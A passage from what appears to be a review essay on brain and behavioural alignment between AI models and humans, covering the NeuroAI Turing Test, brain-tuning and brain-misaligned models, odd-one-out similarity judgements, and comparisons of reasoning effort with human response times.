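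Feather and colleagues (2025) proposed the NeuroAI Turing Test, a standard for how good a score has to be. A model passes if its internal representations resemble a brain's as closely as another brain's do. The researcher measures how well one person's brain activity predicts another's, then applies the same measure to the model. The name refers to Turing's original test, which a machine passes if a judge can't distinguish its conversation from a person's.

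This sets a sensible goal, because people's brains differ and no model could match all of them perfectly. But the comparison favours the model when the recordings are noisy. For example, if two people's voxels share the same signal and each recording contains as much noise as signal, the recordings correlate at 0.5 because both are noisy. A model has no scanner noise, so a perfect one would reach 0.71. A model whose prediction correlates with the true signal at only 0.8 would still score 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57, which is above 0.5, so it would pass despite failing to explain 36% of the signal's variance.

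Comparing the model with an average of several people makes the test harder. With nine people, the average is much less noisy, so the standard rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and the imperfect model fails. Real regressions combine many voxels, which removes some of the noise, but passing the pairwise test still doesn't mean a model has captured everything people share.

### Forty-seven models watching videos

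Höfling and colleagues applied the NeuroAI Turing Test to the 47 vision models mentioned earlier. Ten people had watched three-second videos in an fMRI scanner. They saw each of the 1,000 training videos three times and each of the 102 test videos ten times, so the test recordings were less noisy. The researchers divided the visual cortex into 19 regions, chose each model's best layer for each region on the training videos, and scored that layer on the test videos with both RSA and linear predictivity.

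Three of the best models learned in very different ways. V-JEPA 2 learns to predict hidden parts of videos, CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, and VGGT learns to work out the three-dimensional shape of a scene. The table gives their linear predictivity in six brain regions, scaled so that 1 is how well one person's brain predicts another's on average.

| Region | V-JEPA 2 (giant) | CLIP (ResNet-50) | VGGT |
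|---|---|---|---|
| V1, early vision | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| V4, intermediate | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| V8, ventral | 1.23 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| FFC, which includes face-selective areas | 0.81 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| V3A, dorsal | 1.21 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| MT, motion | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

At least one of the 47 models reached or passed the brain-to-brain level in 13 of the 19 regions. Höfling and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is saturated for linear predictivity in almost all regions. In V1, a V-JEPA 2 model scored 1.10 after normalisation but explained only 17% of the variance in the recordings. The brain-to-brain level was much harder to reach on RSA. The highest-ranked model, another version of V-JEPA 2, reached between 0.30 and 0.86 of that level, depending on the region.

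The researchers repeatedly resampled the ten people to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the best model's average score. They counted any model whose average fell inside this interval as "effectively equivalent" to the best one.

This rule probably produces too many ties. Some people's recordings are cleaner than others', which widens the interval even if it affects all models alike. Suppose one model beats another by 0.01 in each of the ten people, but scores vary enough between people that the interval extends 0.02 either side of the average. Under the rule, the models would count as equivalent, although the first is consistently better. Comparing the models within each person would reveal the difference.

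The benchmark does separate good models from bad ones. More than half of the 47 models came from Taskonomy, a set of networks trained on different tasks using the same 4 million pictures of indoor scenes, and all of these did poorly. The Taskonomy network trained to classify objects explained 11% of the variance in V4, while a network with the same basic architecture trained on ImageNet's much more varied photographs explained 19%. That fits Conwell and colleagues' finding about varied training images, though the two networks may differ in other ways.

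### Matching a region's relations to other regions

Höfling and colleagues then introduced a second test, alignment pattern analysis, to separate the tied models. Each brain region resembles some regions more than others. V1, for example, should predict its neighbour V2 better than it predicts a region that responds to faces. To profile a region, the researchers used one person's activity in it to predict another person's activity in all 19 regions, which gave 19 scores. They did the same with a model layer in place of the first person's region, then correlated the model's profile with the average human profile.

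The profiles were consistent between people. With RSA, the correlation between a person's profile and the average of the others was 0.91 for V1 and 0.68 for V4 and V8, the least consistent regions. The researchers also compared the profiles with a map of the physical connections between regions, averaged over 1,065 other people. V1's profile had a correlation of 0.82 with its connections, but the match was significantly better than chance in only six of the 19 regions (V1, V2, V3 and three dorsal regions), and V4's correlation was 0.06.

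None of the models matched the human profiles as well as people matched each other. Models with tied ordinary scores often had very different profiles, and the highest-scoring model frequently did not have the best profile. The V-JEPA 2 models did particularly badly, partly because a single layer could predict V1 and much higher regions about equally well. When Höfling and colleagues required models to be equivalent to the best one on both the score and the profile, few remained in most regions, and V-JEPA 2 was usually not among them.

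This is further evidence that models with equal brain scores can have different representations. Höfling and colleagues suggest that brains and models share a general-purpose description of natural images, which is enough for a moderate score, but build different computations on top of it. They also argue that a low score allows more of these differences, because there are many more ways to match a brain poorly than closely.

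It is less clear whether a model should have to match the profile to count as brain-like. A layer could represent everything V1 does plus a lot of information about objects. It would then predict the higher regions too well to match V1's profile, even though it lacked none of V1's features. The test would rightly reject this layer as a model of V1, but the rejection wouldn't show that the network lacks something people have.

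The human profiles also compare fMRI data with other fMRI data, while the model's activations are not measured with fMRI. Each voxel combines the activity of many neurons, and signals can blur across the border between neighbouring regions. If this makes neighbouring regions look more alike, it will affect every human profile in the same way, and a perfect model of V1 could fail because its activations lack the same blurring. The agreement with physical connections makes this less of a worry for V1 and V2 than for regions such as V4.

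The researchers chose each layer for its ordinary score, so a different layer of the same model might have had a better profile. A correlation also ignores the overall level of the scores, so a model that predicts every region badly could still have a profile of the right shape. The profile can therefore only supplement the ordinary score, as a similar test does in Jia's L-PACT procedure.

A model that passed both tests would be a much better candidate for a model of that brain region. It could still lack a particular human concept, because each of the 19 numbers in a profile summarises responses to all 102 test videos. If only two or three of those videos showed a robot or a plant, confusing "alive" with "moves by itself" would hardly change any of the numbers.

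## What happens when a model's brain alignment is changed on purpose?

Two models with different brain scores usually differ in many other ways, such as size and training text, so comparing them can't show what brain alignment itself contributes. Researchers can better isolate its effect by raising or lowering one model's brain alignment while keeping as much else as possible the same.

In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) argues that neuroscientists should treat pretrained models much as they treat mice or fruit flies, as complex systems that they did not design but can learn about through experiments. For example, language models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex. Toneva's group suspected that the models were relying on word length, because words with more letters tend to have more speech sounds. When the group disrupted a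 model's information about word length, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

An experiment on shared concepts would have to be equally specific. Suppose researchers removed the information in a model that predicts the brain's response to living things. If that information supports a concept of "alive" like ours, the model should start to misjudge whether plants and robots are alive, while its other abilities stay much the same. Removing the same amount of unrelated information should not have this effect. The main experiments so far have changed brain alignment as a whole and measured general abilities.

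### Making a model less brain-like

Merlin and Toneva made "brain-misaligned" versions of the small language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. They used the *Harry Potter* brain recordings and those of six people reading 11 stories from the *Moth Radio Hour*.

They attached two output layers to each model, one to predict words and one to predict the brain recordings. Ordinary training would adjust both the brain output layer and the model beneath it to improve the prediction. Merlin and Toneva inserted a gradient reversal layer between them, which flips the sign of the adjustment that reaches the model. The output layer keeps trying to predict the brain, while the model learns to give it as little useful information as possible. If $\phi$ stands for the weights of the brain output layer and $\theta$ for the model's own weights, the two are in effect trying to achieve

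$$\min_{\phi}\; L_{\text{brain}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\theta}\; 0.1\,L_{\text{words}} - 10\,L_{\text{brain}}, \qquad L_{\text{brain}} = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} r_v^2$$

Here $r_v$ is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses of voxel $v$, and $V$ is the number of voxels. The correlation is squared because a model with a strong negative correlation would still contain information about the brain responses. The $L_{\text{words}}$ term, the usual error in predicting words, prevents training from lowering the correlations simply by degrading the model's language ability.

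The "brain-preserving" models used for comparison go through the same adversarial training, but with the brain images in random order, so that the images no longer match the text. The training therefore has no consistent brain signal to remove.

The researchers trained separate models for each participant and kept a participant only if the misaligned model predicted brain activity significantly worse than the control and the two models did not differ significantly at word prediction. They then tested the models on more than 200 datasets from the Holmes benchmark. For each dataset, they trained a small classifier to recover a linguistic property from the model's activations, such as a word's part of speech or whether a sentence is grammatical. A model "wins" a dataset if its classifier does significantly better than the other model's over repeated runs.

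| Model | Recordings | Participants with a significant drop in brain alignment | Advantage of the control over all tasks | Areas with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | *Harry Potter* | 7 of 8 | p < 0.001 | All five |
| BERT | *Moth* | 6 of 6 | p < 0.01 | Syntax, semantics |
| GPT-2 | *Harry Potter* | 7 of 8 | p = 0.055 | None |
| GPT-2 | *Moth* | 3 of 6 | Inconsistent | None |
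| Llama | *Harry Potter* | 7 of 8 | p < 0.001 | Syntax, semantics |
| Llama | *Moth* | Unclear | p < 0.001 | Syntax, morphology |

The five areas are syntax, semantics, morphology (word forms), reasoning and discourse (how sentences connect). Averaged over all six combinations, the control won significantly more often than the misaligned model, but no single area showed a significant difference. The count for Llama on the *Moth* stories is unclear because the paper reports a drop for eight participants in a dataset that has six.

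It is hard to tell how much the misaligned models lost, because Merlin and Toneva plot the win rates without stating the numbers and count a tiny but reliable advantage the same as a large one. They also exclude participants for whom the removal failed (for BERT on *Harry Potter*, six of the eight met both conditions). This makes sense, because those participants' models can't be used to test the effect of removal. But it also selects the models that training changed most, and those may be more damaged in every way.

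### What did the misaligned models lose?

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for a model to keep its linguistic competence, but there is a simpler explanation. If a voxel responds differently to nouns and verbs, a model can become less predictive of that voxel by blurring the difference between nouns and verbs. A part-of-speech classifier will then do worse. The same would happen with any signal that depends on the difference between nouns and verbs, whether or not it came from a brain.

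A better control would remove an equally useful signal that has nothing to do with brains. The features of Antonello and Huth's English-to-German translation system would be a good candidate, because representations that predict them well also tend to predict brain activity well. If removing the information that predicts those features did as much damage to grammar and meaning, there would be no reason to attribute the damage to the loss of brain alignment. Randomly ordered brain images can't serve this purpose because they contain little that a model could consistently learn to remove, so the control models may have changed less.

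The check on word prediction is also limited. Merlin and Toneva tested it on held-out parts of the same stories, so a misaligned model could have become worse at other kinds of text. A difference that isn't statistically significant may also still be real. Some of the Holmes tasks involve simple properties. The Holmes syntax section includes sentence length, for example, and a model could lose information about length along with other brain-predictive information without losing any grammar.

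Still, the results are some evidence that brain scores reflect more than timing and position. If a model predicted brain activity only because it encoded how far into a story it was, removing that information should have barely lowered its scores on tests of meaning.

A model could lose much of its brain alignment and still predict the next word in these stories about as well, so it did not need that alignment for its main training task. This counts slightly against the idea that models must become brain-like to perform well. The evidence is limited because Merlin and Toneva measured alignment only at the last block, and earlier layers may have kept more of it.

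Holmes includes tests of whether a sentence's subject or object is animate, which come close to the concept "alive". Merlin and Toneva don't appear to report animacy results separately, because they break down their results only for phenomena with more than five datasets. Even a drop on those tests would show only that the information had become harder to read from the model's activations, since the classifiers don't test whether the model uses that information.

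Switching off parts of a model comes closer to testing whether the model uses them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment on 18 language models in which researchers identified language-selective units with the same kind of comparison that locates the language network in people. Switching off these units hurt performance on language benchmarks far more than switching off random units, so the models depend on them. The selected units also matched the human language network better than random units did. But the researchers chose these units because they responded to language, and both results could follow from that choice.

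### Training models on brain recordings

The opposite experiment is brain-tuning, which means fine-tuning a model to predict brain recordings. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) brain-tuned three speech models: Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and the encoder of Whisper, each with about 90 million parameters. They used recordings from eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. Earlier work had found that speech models predict the brain's language regions mostly through low-level features such as combinations of speech sounds, so these models had much room to improve.

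Brain-tuning improved Wav2vec2.0's and HuBERT's scores in the later language regions by 30% on a story kept out of training. Whisper's score did not improve significantly, and none of the models improved significantly in the primary auditory regions. All three models relied less on low-level features after brain-tuning. They also became better at most of the speech tasks the researchers tried, such as identifying a spoken word or matching a request like "Wake me up at eight o'clock" to one of 46 actions, with recognising emotion the only exception.

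The actual brain responses mattered. Models tuned on mismatched recordings generally did worse than the original models, and training Wav2vec2.0 further on the story audio alone changed little. But when Moussa and colleagues trained Wav2vec2.0 to predict the activations of Llama 2, a text model, instead of brain recordings, it did slightly better than the brain-tuned version on the two tasks where brain-tuning had helped most.

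They see this as a sign that brain-tuning teaches the model about meaning, because a text model should contain a lot of information about meaning. The two tasks make this doubtful. One was to identify the speech sounds in a clip, and the other was to sort sentences into three groups that differed mainly in which sounds and dialect features they were meant to cover. Whatever the models learned, they could learn it as well from a text model as from a brain.

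Another of their tests is more relevant to concepts. Speech models tend to place "divine" closer to "divide", which is similar in sound, than to "god", which is related in meaning. After brain-tuning, this bias towards sound weakened in the later layers. That is a step towards grouping words by meaning, as people can, but it is little evidence of where the model's concepts begin and end.

Whisper improved substantially on the speech tasks, although its brain score in the language regions did not rise significantly, so brain data can help a model without making it measurably more brain-aligned. The benefits shrank as models grew larger while the amount of brain data stayed the same. Toneva writes that later brain-tuned models also predict the brain activity of new people hearing new stories, and that their internal organisation better matches the order of processing in the brain, but the essay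 gives no figures.

Merlin and Toneva also brain-tuned their three language models. The tuned models significantly outperformed the brain-preserving ones in all six combinations of model and dataset, but part of that advantage may exist because adversarial training on mismatched images damaged the brain-preserving models. The tuned models were significantly better overall than the original models in four of the six combinations.

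Training can also raise brain alignment without using brain data. *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment* (2022) tested four language models trained on summaries of books. All four became better at predicting brain activity, although three did not become better at predicting words. The paper attributes the improvement to the models' deeper understanding of the stories.

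Vision models have gained less from brain data. Gokce and colleagues fine-tuned networks to both classify photographs and predict neural recordings. For a small vision transformer, average brain alignment rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while classification accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Four other networks showed the same trade-off. Tuning on one dataset usually raised scores on others by up to about 0.01 or 0.02, even on those recorded with a different method. The networks therefore learned a little about visual responses in general, rather than the quirks of one dataset.

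Becoming more brain-like is evidently not the same as becoming more capable. Whether brain-tuning makes a model's judgements more human-like is a separate question. Dapello and colleagues, cited by Gokce and colleagues, reported in 2023 that aligning a vision model with macaque IT recordings made its behaviour more like people's and made it more robust to adversarial images. For the convergence question, similarity to human behaviour is a more useful outcome than accuracy.

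### Can brain recordings improve reasoning?

Most brain-tuning uses recordings of people listening to stories or looking at pictures. But *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026) used fMRI recordings of ten people solving 70 logic problems. Some problems were about categories ("All blons are pink", "Ken is a blon") and others about order (Ned is slower than Max, Max is slower than Sam). The participants judged whether a conclusion followed. The made-up words kept them from relying on what they knew about real things.

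The researchers first measured how well ten language models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, align with brain regions involved in deduction. The correlations, divided by a noise ceiling, were about 0.76 across all problems but only about 0.27 within each type of problem. The researchers report these figures as 76% and 27% of the explainable variance, but the correlations must be squared to give shares of variance, which are about 58% and 7%. Much of the score across all problems comes from the difference between category problems and order problems, which even untrained models can pick up from the wording.

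They then used the recordings to change the models. For a problem that a model got wrong and a person got right, they fitted a regression with weights $W$ from the model's activations $x$ to the person's brain response $y$. They calculated which change in the activations would make the predicted response more similar to the real one:

$$g = \nabla_x\, S(Wx,\, y) = W^{\top}\,\nabla_{Wx}\, S$$

$S$ measures the similarity between the two responses. The gradient on the right is the desired change in the predicted brain response, and $W^{\top}$ converts it into a change in the activations. The researchers moved the activations step by step in the direction $g$ and regularly checked the model's answer.

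The procedure corrected every wrong answer in the six models tested. But the researchers stopped as soon as the answer was right, and counted a problem as solved if any of the ten people's recordings worked. The models could answer only "True" or "False", so a large enough change would often flip the answer. A similar procedure turned up to 37.6% of the models' correct answers into wrong ones. Random signals corrected fewer errors than brain recordings, especially when only small changes were allowed, so the recordings did contribute something.

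Problems that Xiao and colleagues had not used to find the successful directions provide a better test. On these, an average of the directions improved four of the six models. The researchers also fine-tuned all ten models on the correct answers, with and without the brain signals. Adding the signals raised accuracy on new problems by an average of 2.2 percentage points, with gains ranging from 0.5 to 6.4.

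The more widely repeated figure, a gain of up to 13 points, comes from Mistral-7B on a different kind of logic problem. It compares the best of five runs with brain signals (83.7%) to the best of five without them (70.5%). The average gain of 2.2 points is a much better guide to the method's effect.

Some of that gain may have little to do with human reasoning, because fine-tuning with random signals also beat fine-tuning on answers alone, though by less than fine-tuning with real recordings did. The recordings might also contain the answers. Participants answered by pressing one of two buttons, and the chosen brain regions include the precentral gyrus, which contains the motor cortex. The researchers used recordings only from people who had answered correctly, so the button press would match the right answer. In a related test, replacing the recordings with the correct labels worked no better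 than random signals, so leaked answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The method also worked on recordings of 20 people comparing pairs of images.

The models' ordinary brain scores did not consistently rise after this training. Xiao and colleagues point out that people also make mistakes on these problems, averaging 86.4% correct, and that their method concentrates on cases where the model is wrong. Brain recordings may thus help a model reason without making its representations more like a person's overall. Because the problems use made-up words such as "blon", the gains concern relations such as "all" and "slower than" rather than the meanings of those words.

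### Using a model to control brain activity

Researchers can also intervene on the brain by choosing what people read. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) used the Tuckute2024 recordings of people reading 1,000 sentences to fit an encoding model that predicts the language network's response to a sentence from GPT2-XL's activations. They then searched for new sentences that the encoding model predicted would produce unusually strong or weak responses. According to EL Gazette, a trade publication, they searched 1.8 million sentences and chose 250 of each kind.

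The "drive" sentences produced strong responses in the language areas of people who had not taken part in the first experiment, and the "suppress" sentences produced weak ones, as predicted. This was a harder test than predicting responses to held-out sentences from the original set, because the search selected sentences with extreme predicted responses. If the encoding model's predictions had depended on a coincidence in the first 1,000 sentences, many of them would probably have been wrong.

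Tuckute and colleagues then examined why the chosen sentences were effective and found that the brain's response depended largely on a sentence's surprisal and how well-formed it was. To estimate these, a model must capture the patterns of ordinary English well, but it doesn't need to divide the world into the same categories as a human reader.

The experiment controlled the strength of the response, a single number for each sentence. "The clarinet forgave the hurricane" and "His promise boiled the violin" might well produce equally strong responses, although they share hardly any concepts. Because very different thoughts can produce the same level of activity, a model can predict and even control that level without representing the thoughts as the reader does.

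Researchers could adapt the method to test a concept by predicting the pattern of activity across many voxels instead of the overall strength of that activity. They could use the model to choose sentences about plants and robots for which "alive" and "moves by itself" imply different patterns, then see which pattern appears in readers' brains.

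## Do models sort and judge concepts as people do?

Researchers can compare a model's concepts with people's by giving both the same objects to sort or problems to solve, which requires no brain scans.

### The odd-one-out task

The largest set of such judgements comes from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object with ordinary English names, such as "knife" and "cat". Participants see three objects and pick the one least like the other two. Nobody tells them what "like" means, so they decide which properties matter, and there is no correct answer. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that the dataset contains 4.70 million responses from 12,340 people.

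There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three of the 1,854 objects, so people have answered less than half a percent of the possible questions. To predict the rest, Hebart and colleagues, who collected the answers, gave each object a score on a small number of dimensions. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, describe the method. If $x_i$ is the list of scores for object $i$, the similarity of two objects is $x_i \cdot x_j$, which means multiplying their scores on each dimension and adding up the results. The predicted chance that a person picks object $k$ as the odd one out is

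$$P(k) = \frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, give a knife, a table and a candelabra as an example of a hard choice. Suppose that only two dimensions matter here, with these invented scores:

| Object | Metallic | Furnishing |
|---|---|---|
| Knife | 1.0 | 0 |
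| Table | 0 | 1.0 |
| Candelabra | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The similarity is 1.2 for the knife and candelabra, 0.9 for the table and candelabra, and 0 for the knife and table. The exponentials of these numbers are 3.32, 2.46 and 1, which add up to 6.78. Dividing each by that total, the model predicts that 49% of people will pick the table as the odd one out, 36% the knife and 15% the candelabra. The choice is much easier with a cat, a dog and a candelabra. If the cat and dog each score 2 on "animal-related" and neither shares anything with the candelabra, the model predicts that 96% of people will pick the candelabra.

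The fitting procedure starts from random scores and adjusts them to make people's actual answers as probable as possible:

$$\min_{x\ge 0}\; -\sum_{t}\log P(\text{answer}_t) + \lambda\sum_{i,f} x_{if}$$

Here $t$ runs over the answers and $f$ over the dimensions. The last term penalises every score above zero, so most scores end up at or near zero. Scores also can't be negative, so each dimension marks a property that some objects have and most lack. This makes the dimensions, such as "metallic", "animal-related" and "textile", fairly easy to name. Hebart and colleagues found 66 dimensions after fitting about 4.1 million answers from 72 random starting points and keeping the most reproducible result. The number of dimensions had levelled off as the data grew, so more answers of the same kind would probably add few.

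These dimensions are much closer to human concepts than a voxel's response is, because they come from people's choices and people can name them. But they describe everyday objects, and E and colleagues say the few more abstract dimensions, such as "valuable" and "weapon-related", don't show that the set covers abstract thought.

People also disagree with one another, which limits how many of their answers any model can match. In the knife example, the best a model can do is always pick the table, which matches only 49% of the answers. Hebart and colleagues collected 25 responses to each of 1,000 triplets and estimated a ceiling of about 67%, or nearly 69% in the later, larger dataset. Random guessing would match 33%.

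### Which models agree with people?

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues tested whether networks that classify photographs more accurately also agree more with people about which of three pictures is the odd one out. They found the two pictures with the most similar activations and counted the third as the network's answer. Agreement with people had almost no relation to accuracy on ImageNet (r = 0.099). The more accurate networks did do better when a standard list of categories determined the right answer, so they had become better at distinguishing categories without coming to weigh them as people do.

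A network's size and architecture also had little effect on how well it agreed with people. Its training objective and data mattered more. Networks trained on captioned pictures, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, agreed with people substantially better. Agreement was good on properties related to animals and food but poor on those related to sport or royalty, especially among networks trained on ImageNet.

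A linear transformation fitted to people's answers greatly improved the networks' agreement with people, even on objects left out of the fitting. It also carried over to two other experiments, in which people arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. The networks therefore contained much of the information that people use, but weighted it differently. This is fairly encouraging for supervising models with labels, because a classifier fitted to human labels can also change the weights, but it weakens the claim that networks organise the world as people do without help.

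In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner and colleagues (2025) used much the same method to find the dimensions underlying similarity in people and in an image network. They found that the network relied more on visual properties, while people relied more on meaning. An overall agreement score can hide this difference because objects with similar meanings, such as a violin and a cello, often look similar too.

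Language models seem closer to people. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Du and colleagues had language models, including some that process pictures, make the odd-one-out choices themselves. The dimensions behind those choices resembled human ones and also corresponded to activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places. The match with people's choices is more useful, because almost any sensible way of sorting objects separates faces from places, which makes matching those regions a fairly easy test.

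These models were also trained on a huge amount of human writing about knives, tables and animals. They would probably learn how people group such things even if their concepts were very different from people's in areas that people seldom write about.

### Training models on human judgements

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) used the THINGS answers to change vision models. There weren't enough answers to retrain a large model directly, so the researchers fitted a linear transformation to one model to make its similarities match people's. This raised its agreement with people on test triplets to 61.7%, against an estimated ceiling of 66.7%. They then used this "teacher" model to assign a probability to each possible answer for a very large number of new triplets from ImageNet,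 and fine-tuned other models to reproduce those probabilities. They call this method AligNet.

They also collected a new set of human judgements, called Levels, with three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets contain objects from broadly different categories, and fine triplets contain objects from a single category. Boundary triplets test whether people and models notice that one picture belongs to a different category from the other two. The table shows the percentage agreement with the majority of people.

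| Triplets | Agreement among people | Models before training | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 61.9 | 36.1 to 57.4 | 65.7 to 68.6 |
| Fine | 65.9 | 46.0 to 57.7, with one at 62.9 | 58.9 to 62.9 |
| Boundary | 89.2 | 82.0 to 93.7 for classifiers and image-text models, 70.4 for a captioning model | Up to 93.2 |

Before AligNet training, many models could already identify the boundaries of ordinary categories, as expected of classifiers trained on human category labels. They did much worse at judging how the categories relate. A standard image classifier had the lowest score on coarse triplets, 36.1%, which is barely better than guessing. It placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, apparently because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After AligNet training, it placed lizards closer to other animals.

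A model can score above the level of agreement among people without understanding the categories better than they do. If 70% of people pick the same object, a model that also picks it matches the majority every time, while an individual matches it only 70% of the time.

Training also brought the models' uncertainty closer to people's. For coarse triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times was at most 0.18 before training and about 0.5 afterwards. This matters for oversight because a model that is unsure where people are unsure could flag cases that need a second look. The trained models were better at classifying unfamiliar pictures, too. Two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better vision models did on Levels before AligNet training. Much more capable models have since replaced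 both Gemini models.

In October 2026, E and colleagues tried to teach multimodal language models the reasons for people's choices as well as the choices. They estimated which dimension mattered most in each triplet by removing each dimension in turn and recalculating the prediction. In the knife example, removing "metallic" lowers the predicted share of people who pick the table from 49% to 22%, while removing "furnishing" raises it to 62%. "Metallic" makes the larger difference, so they treated it as the reason for the choice. Another language model then wrote an explanation based on it, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models on 80,000 of these explained choices, mixed with about 229,000 examples of other tasks.

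They tested the models on 453,642 new triplets. The table gives the percentage of human choices that each model matched.

| Model | Answering immediately | Reasoning step by step | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | 41.5 | 53.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 40.5 | 52.3 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | 37.1 | 55.4 | 56.2 |

Fine-tuning brought all three models to about 57%, well below the ceiling of nearly 69%. E and colleagues suggest the gap arose because they gave only one reason for each choice, although people often weigh several, and because they used only about 2% of the available training triplets. In a sample of the explanations, an independent model rated only about 70% as logically valid and 55% as free of forced associations.

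The 57% limit probably comes from this training method and these models, because other models have done better. The older Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion parameters, improved from 56.6% to 59.3% with the same training, measured on a sixth of the test triplets. The AligNet teacher reached 61.7% with only a linear transformation of a vision model.

It is also unclear how much the explanations helped. E and colleagues mainly compare their models with prompted versions and with Centaur, a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Training the same models on the choices alone would be a better comparison. Simply telling the 4-billion-parameter model which dimension mattered lowered its agreement from 53.4% to 49.0%.

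### Which topics do brain predictions miss?

Odd-one-out judgements concern single objects. In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for differences in how people and models process stories. They used GPT2-XL to predict MEG recordings of eight people reading one chapter of *Harry Potter* and four reading the next, holding out continuous stretches of text for testing. They also recorded one person listening to six stories from *The Moth*. They then compared the 100 sentences for which the predicted brain responses had the largest errors with 100 for which the predictions were accurate.

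To find out what the badly predicted sentences had in common, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 propose descriptions and a second language model check them on other sentences. Many of the top descriptions for *Harry Potter* involved emotion or conflict, and another described characters interacting with their surroundings. They summarised these as two gaps, one in social and emotional intelligence and the other in physical common sense. Ten people who compared pairs of sentences also found that the top descriptions fitted the badly predicted sentences better than the lowest-ranked descriptions did.

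The evidence for these topics is rather weak. "Complex sentence structures or grammar" tied for first on the list but isn't one of the two gaps. The description about characters and their surroundings was not quite significant (p = 0.059). Only one of the top ten descriptions for the *Moth* stories was significant, and it concerned fiction or exaggeration.

The measure of error may also exaggerate how badly the model predicts responses to emotional passages. Zhou and colleagues used the squared difference between the predicted and recorded responses. If an exciting sentence doubles the brain's response and the model still predicts the same proportion of it, the squared error is four times as large.

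Their fine-tuning experiment is more convincing. They trained GPT2-XL on 33,400 questions about people's feelings and social situations, and separately on 16,100 questions about everyday physical tasks. Each version predicted most MEG channels better than the original model did from about 50 to 275 or 300 milliseconds after a word appeared. The social training helped more with words that human raters had marked as social, and the physical training more with words marked as physical, though only during part of that period. Neither version became noticeably better at predicting text from the book, so general language ability doesn't explain the gain. But outside the main language period, the physical version predicted almost all channels worse than the original.

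These results suggest that GPT2-XL lacked some social and physical information that the brain responses reflect. Newer models may well have it. But failing to predict part of a brain response doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the concept. A reader's response to a frightening scene includes being frightened, and a model could recognise fear in every case where a person would and still fail to predict that part of the response.

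### Do models and people find the same problems hard?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can compare the length of those steps with the time people spend thinking. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave people and models seven types of problem. Models wrote more tokens on problems that took people longer. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the figures for DeepSeek-R1. The correlation averaged 0.57 within types and was 0.97 across types, though the second figure is based on only seven points. Arithmetic took the least effort, and visual puzzles with coloured grids took the most.

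In a letter to the same journal, *PNAS*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) objected that the correlation doesn't show a shared process (*Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*). When they varied how much reasoning gpt-oss-120b wrote, including removing it entirely, its accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much for one-digit addition as for two-digit addition, though people took longer on the two-digit problems. Vankov and colleagues suggested that models write more about hard problems because their training data pair hard problems with long solutions.

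In their reply, de Varda and colleagues argued that the written reasoning is linked to accuracy and reflects what makes a problem complex. They had already told another critic that the correlation was a fact worth explaining, not proof that models and people use the same algorithm. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that they still wanted to know whether the models represent information as the brain does. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) similarly treats the match as a sign that different systems may face similar constraints.

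Hu and Wang tested the arithmetic objection more thoroughly, using two gpt-oss models at three effort settings. They compared easier and harder problems in four ways, for example by whether the problem required carrying a digit. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. This counts against the idea that the models write a fixed amount of padding, but they could produce this result without thinking as people do. Carrying a digit adds a step to the usual written method, so anything that follows that method will take longer.

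Hu and Wang also found that the effort setting didn't affect the correlation with human response times. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because on arithmetic the setting barely changed how much the models wrote. Vankov and colleagues' test without any written reasoning avoids this problem, but if the problems are easy for a model, it will get them right either way, and reasoning models make almost no mistakes on the arithmetic.

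Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the same data and found a difference that the original correlations could not detect. On the visual puzzles, models again tended to write more about puzzles that took people longer, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But people who solved a given puzzle had spent about 27% longer on it, on average, than people who failed, whereas models wrote more when they failed. People seem to give up on some puzzles early, while models keep going without making progress. Intuitive reasoning problems showed a similar pattern. For relational reasoning, the direction of the models' result depended on whether Wang analysed the models separately or together with people.

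People and models can thus rank problems similarly by difficulty and still respond to difficulty in different ways. Similar rankings also don't show that people and models give the same answers. A person and a model might both take a long time to decide whether a virus is alive, for example, and could still disagree.

### Do brain scores predict agreement in judgement?

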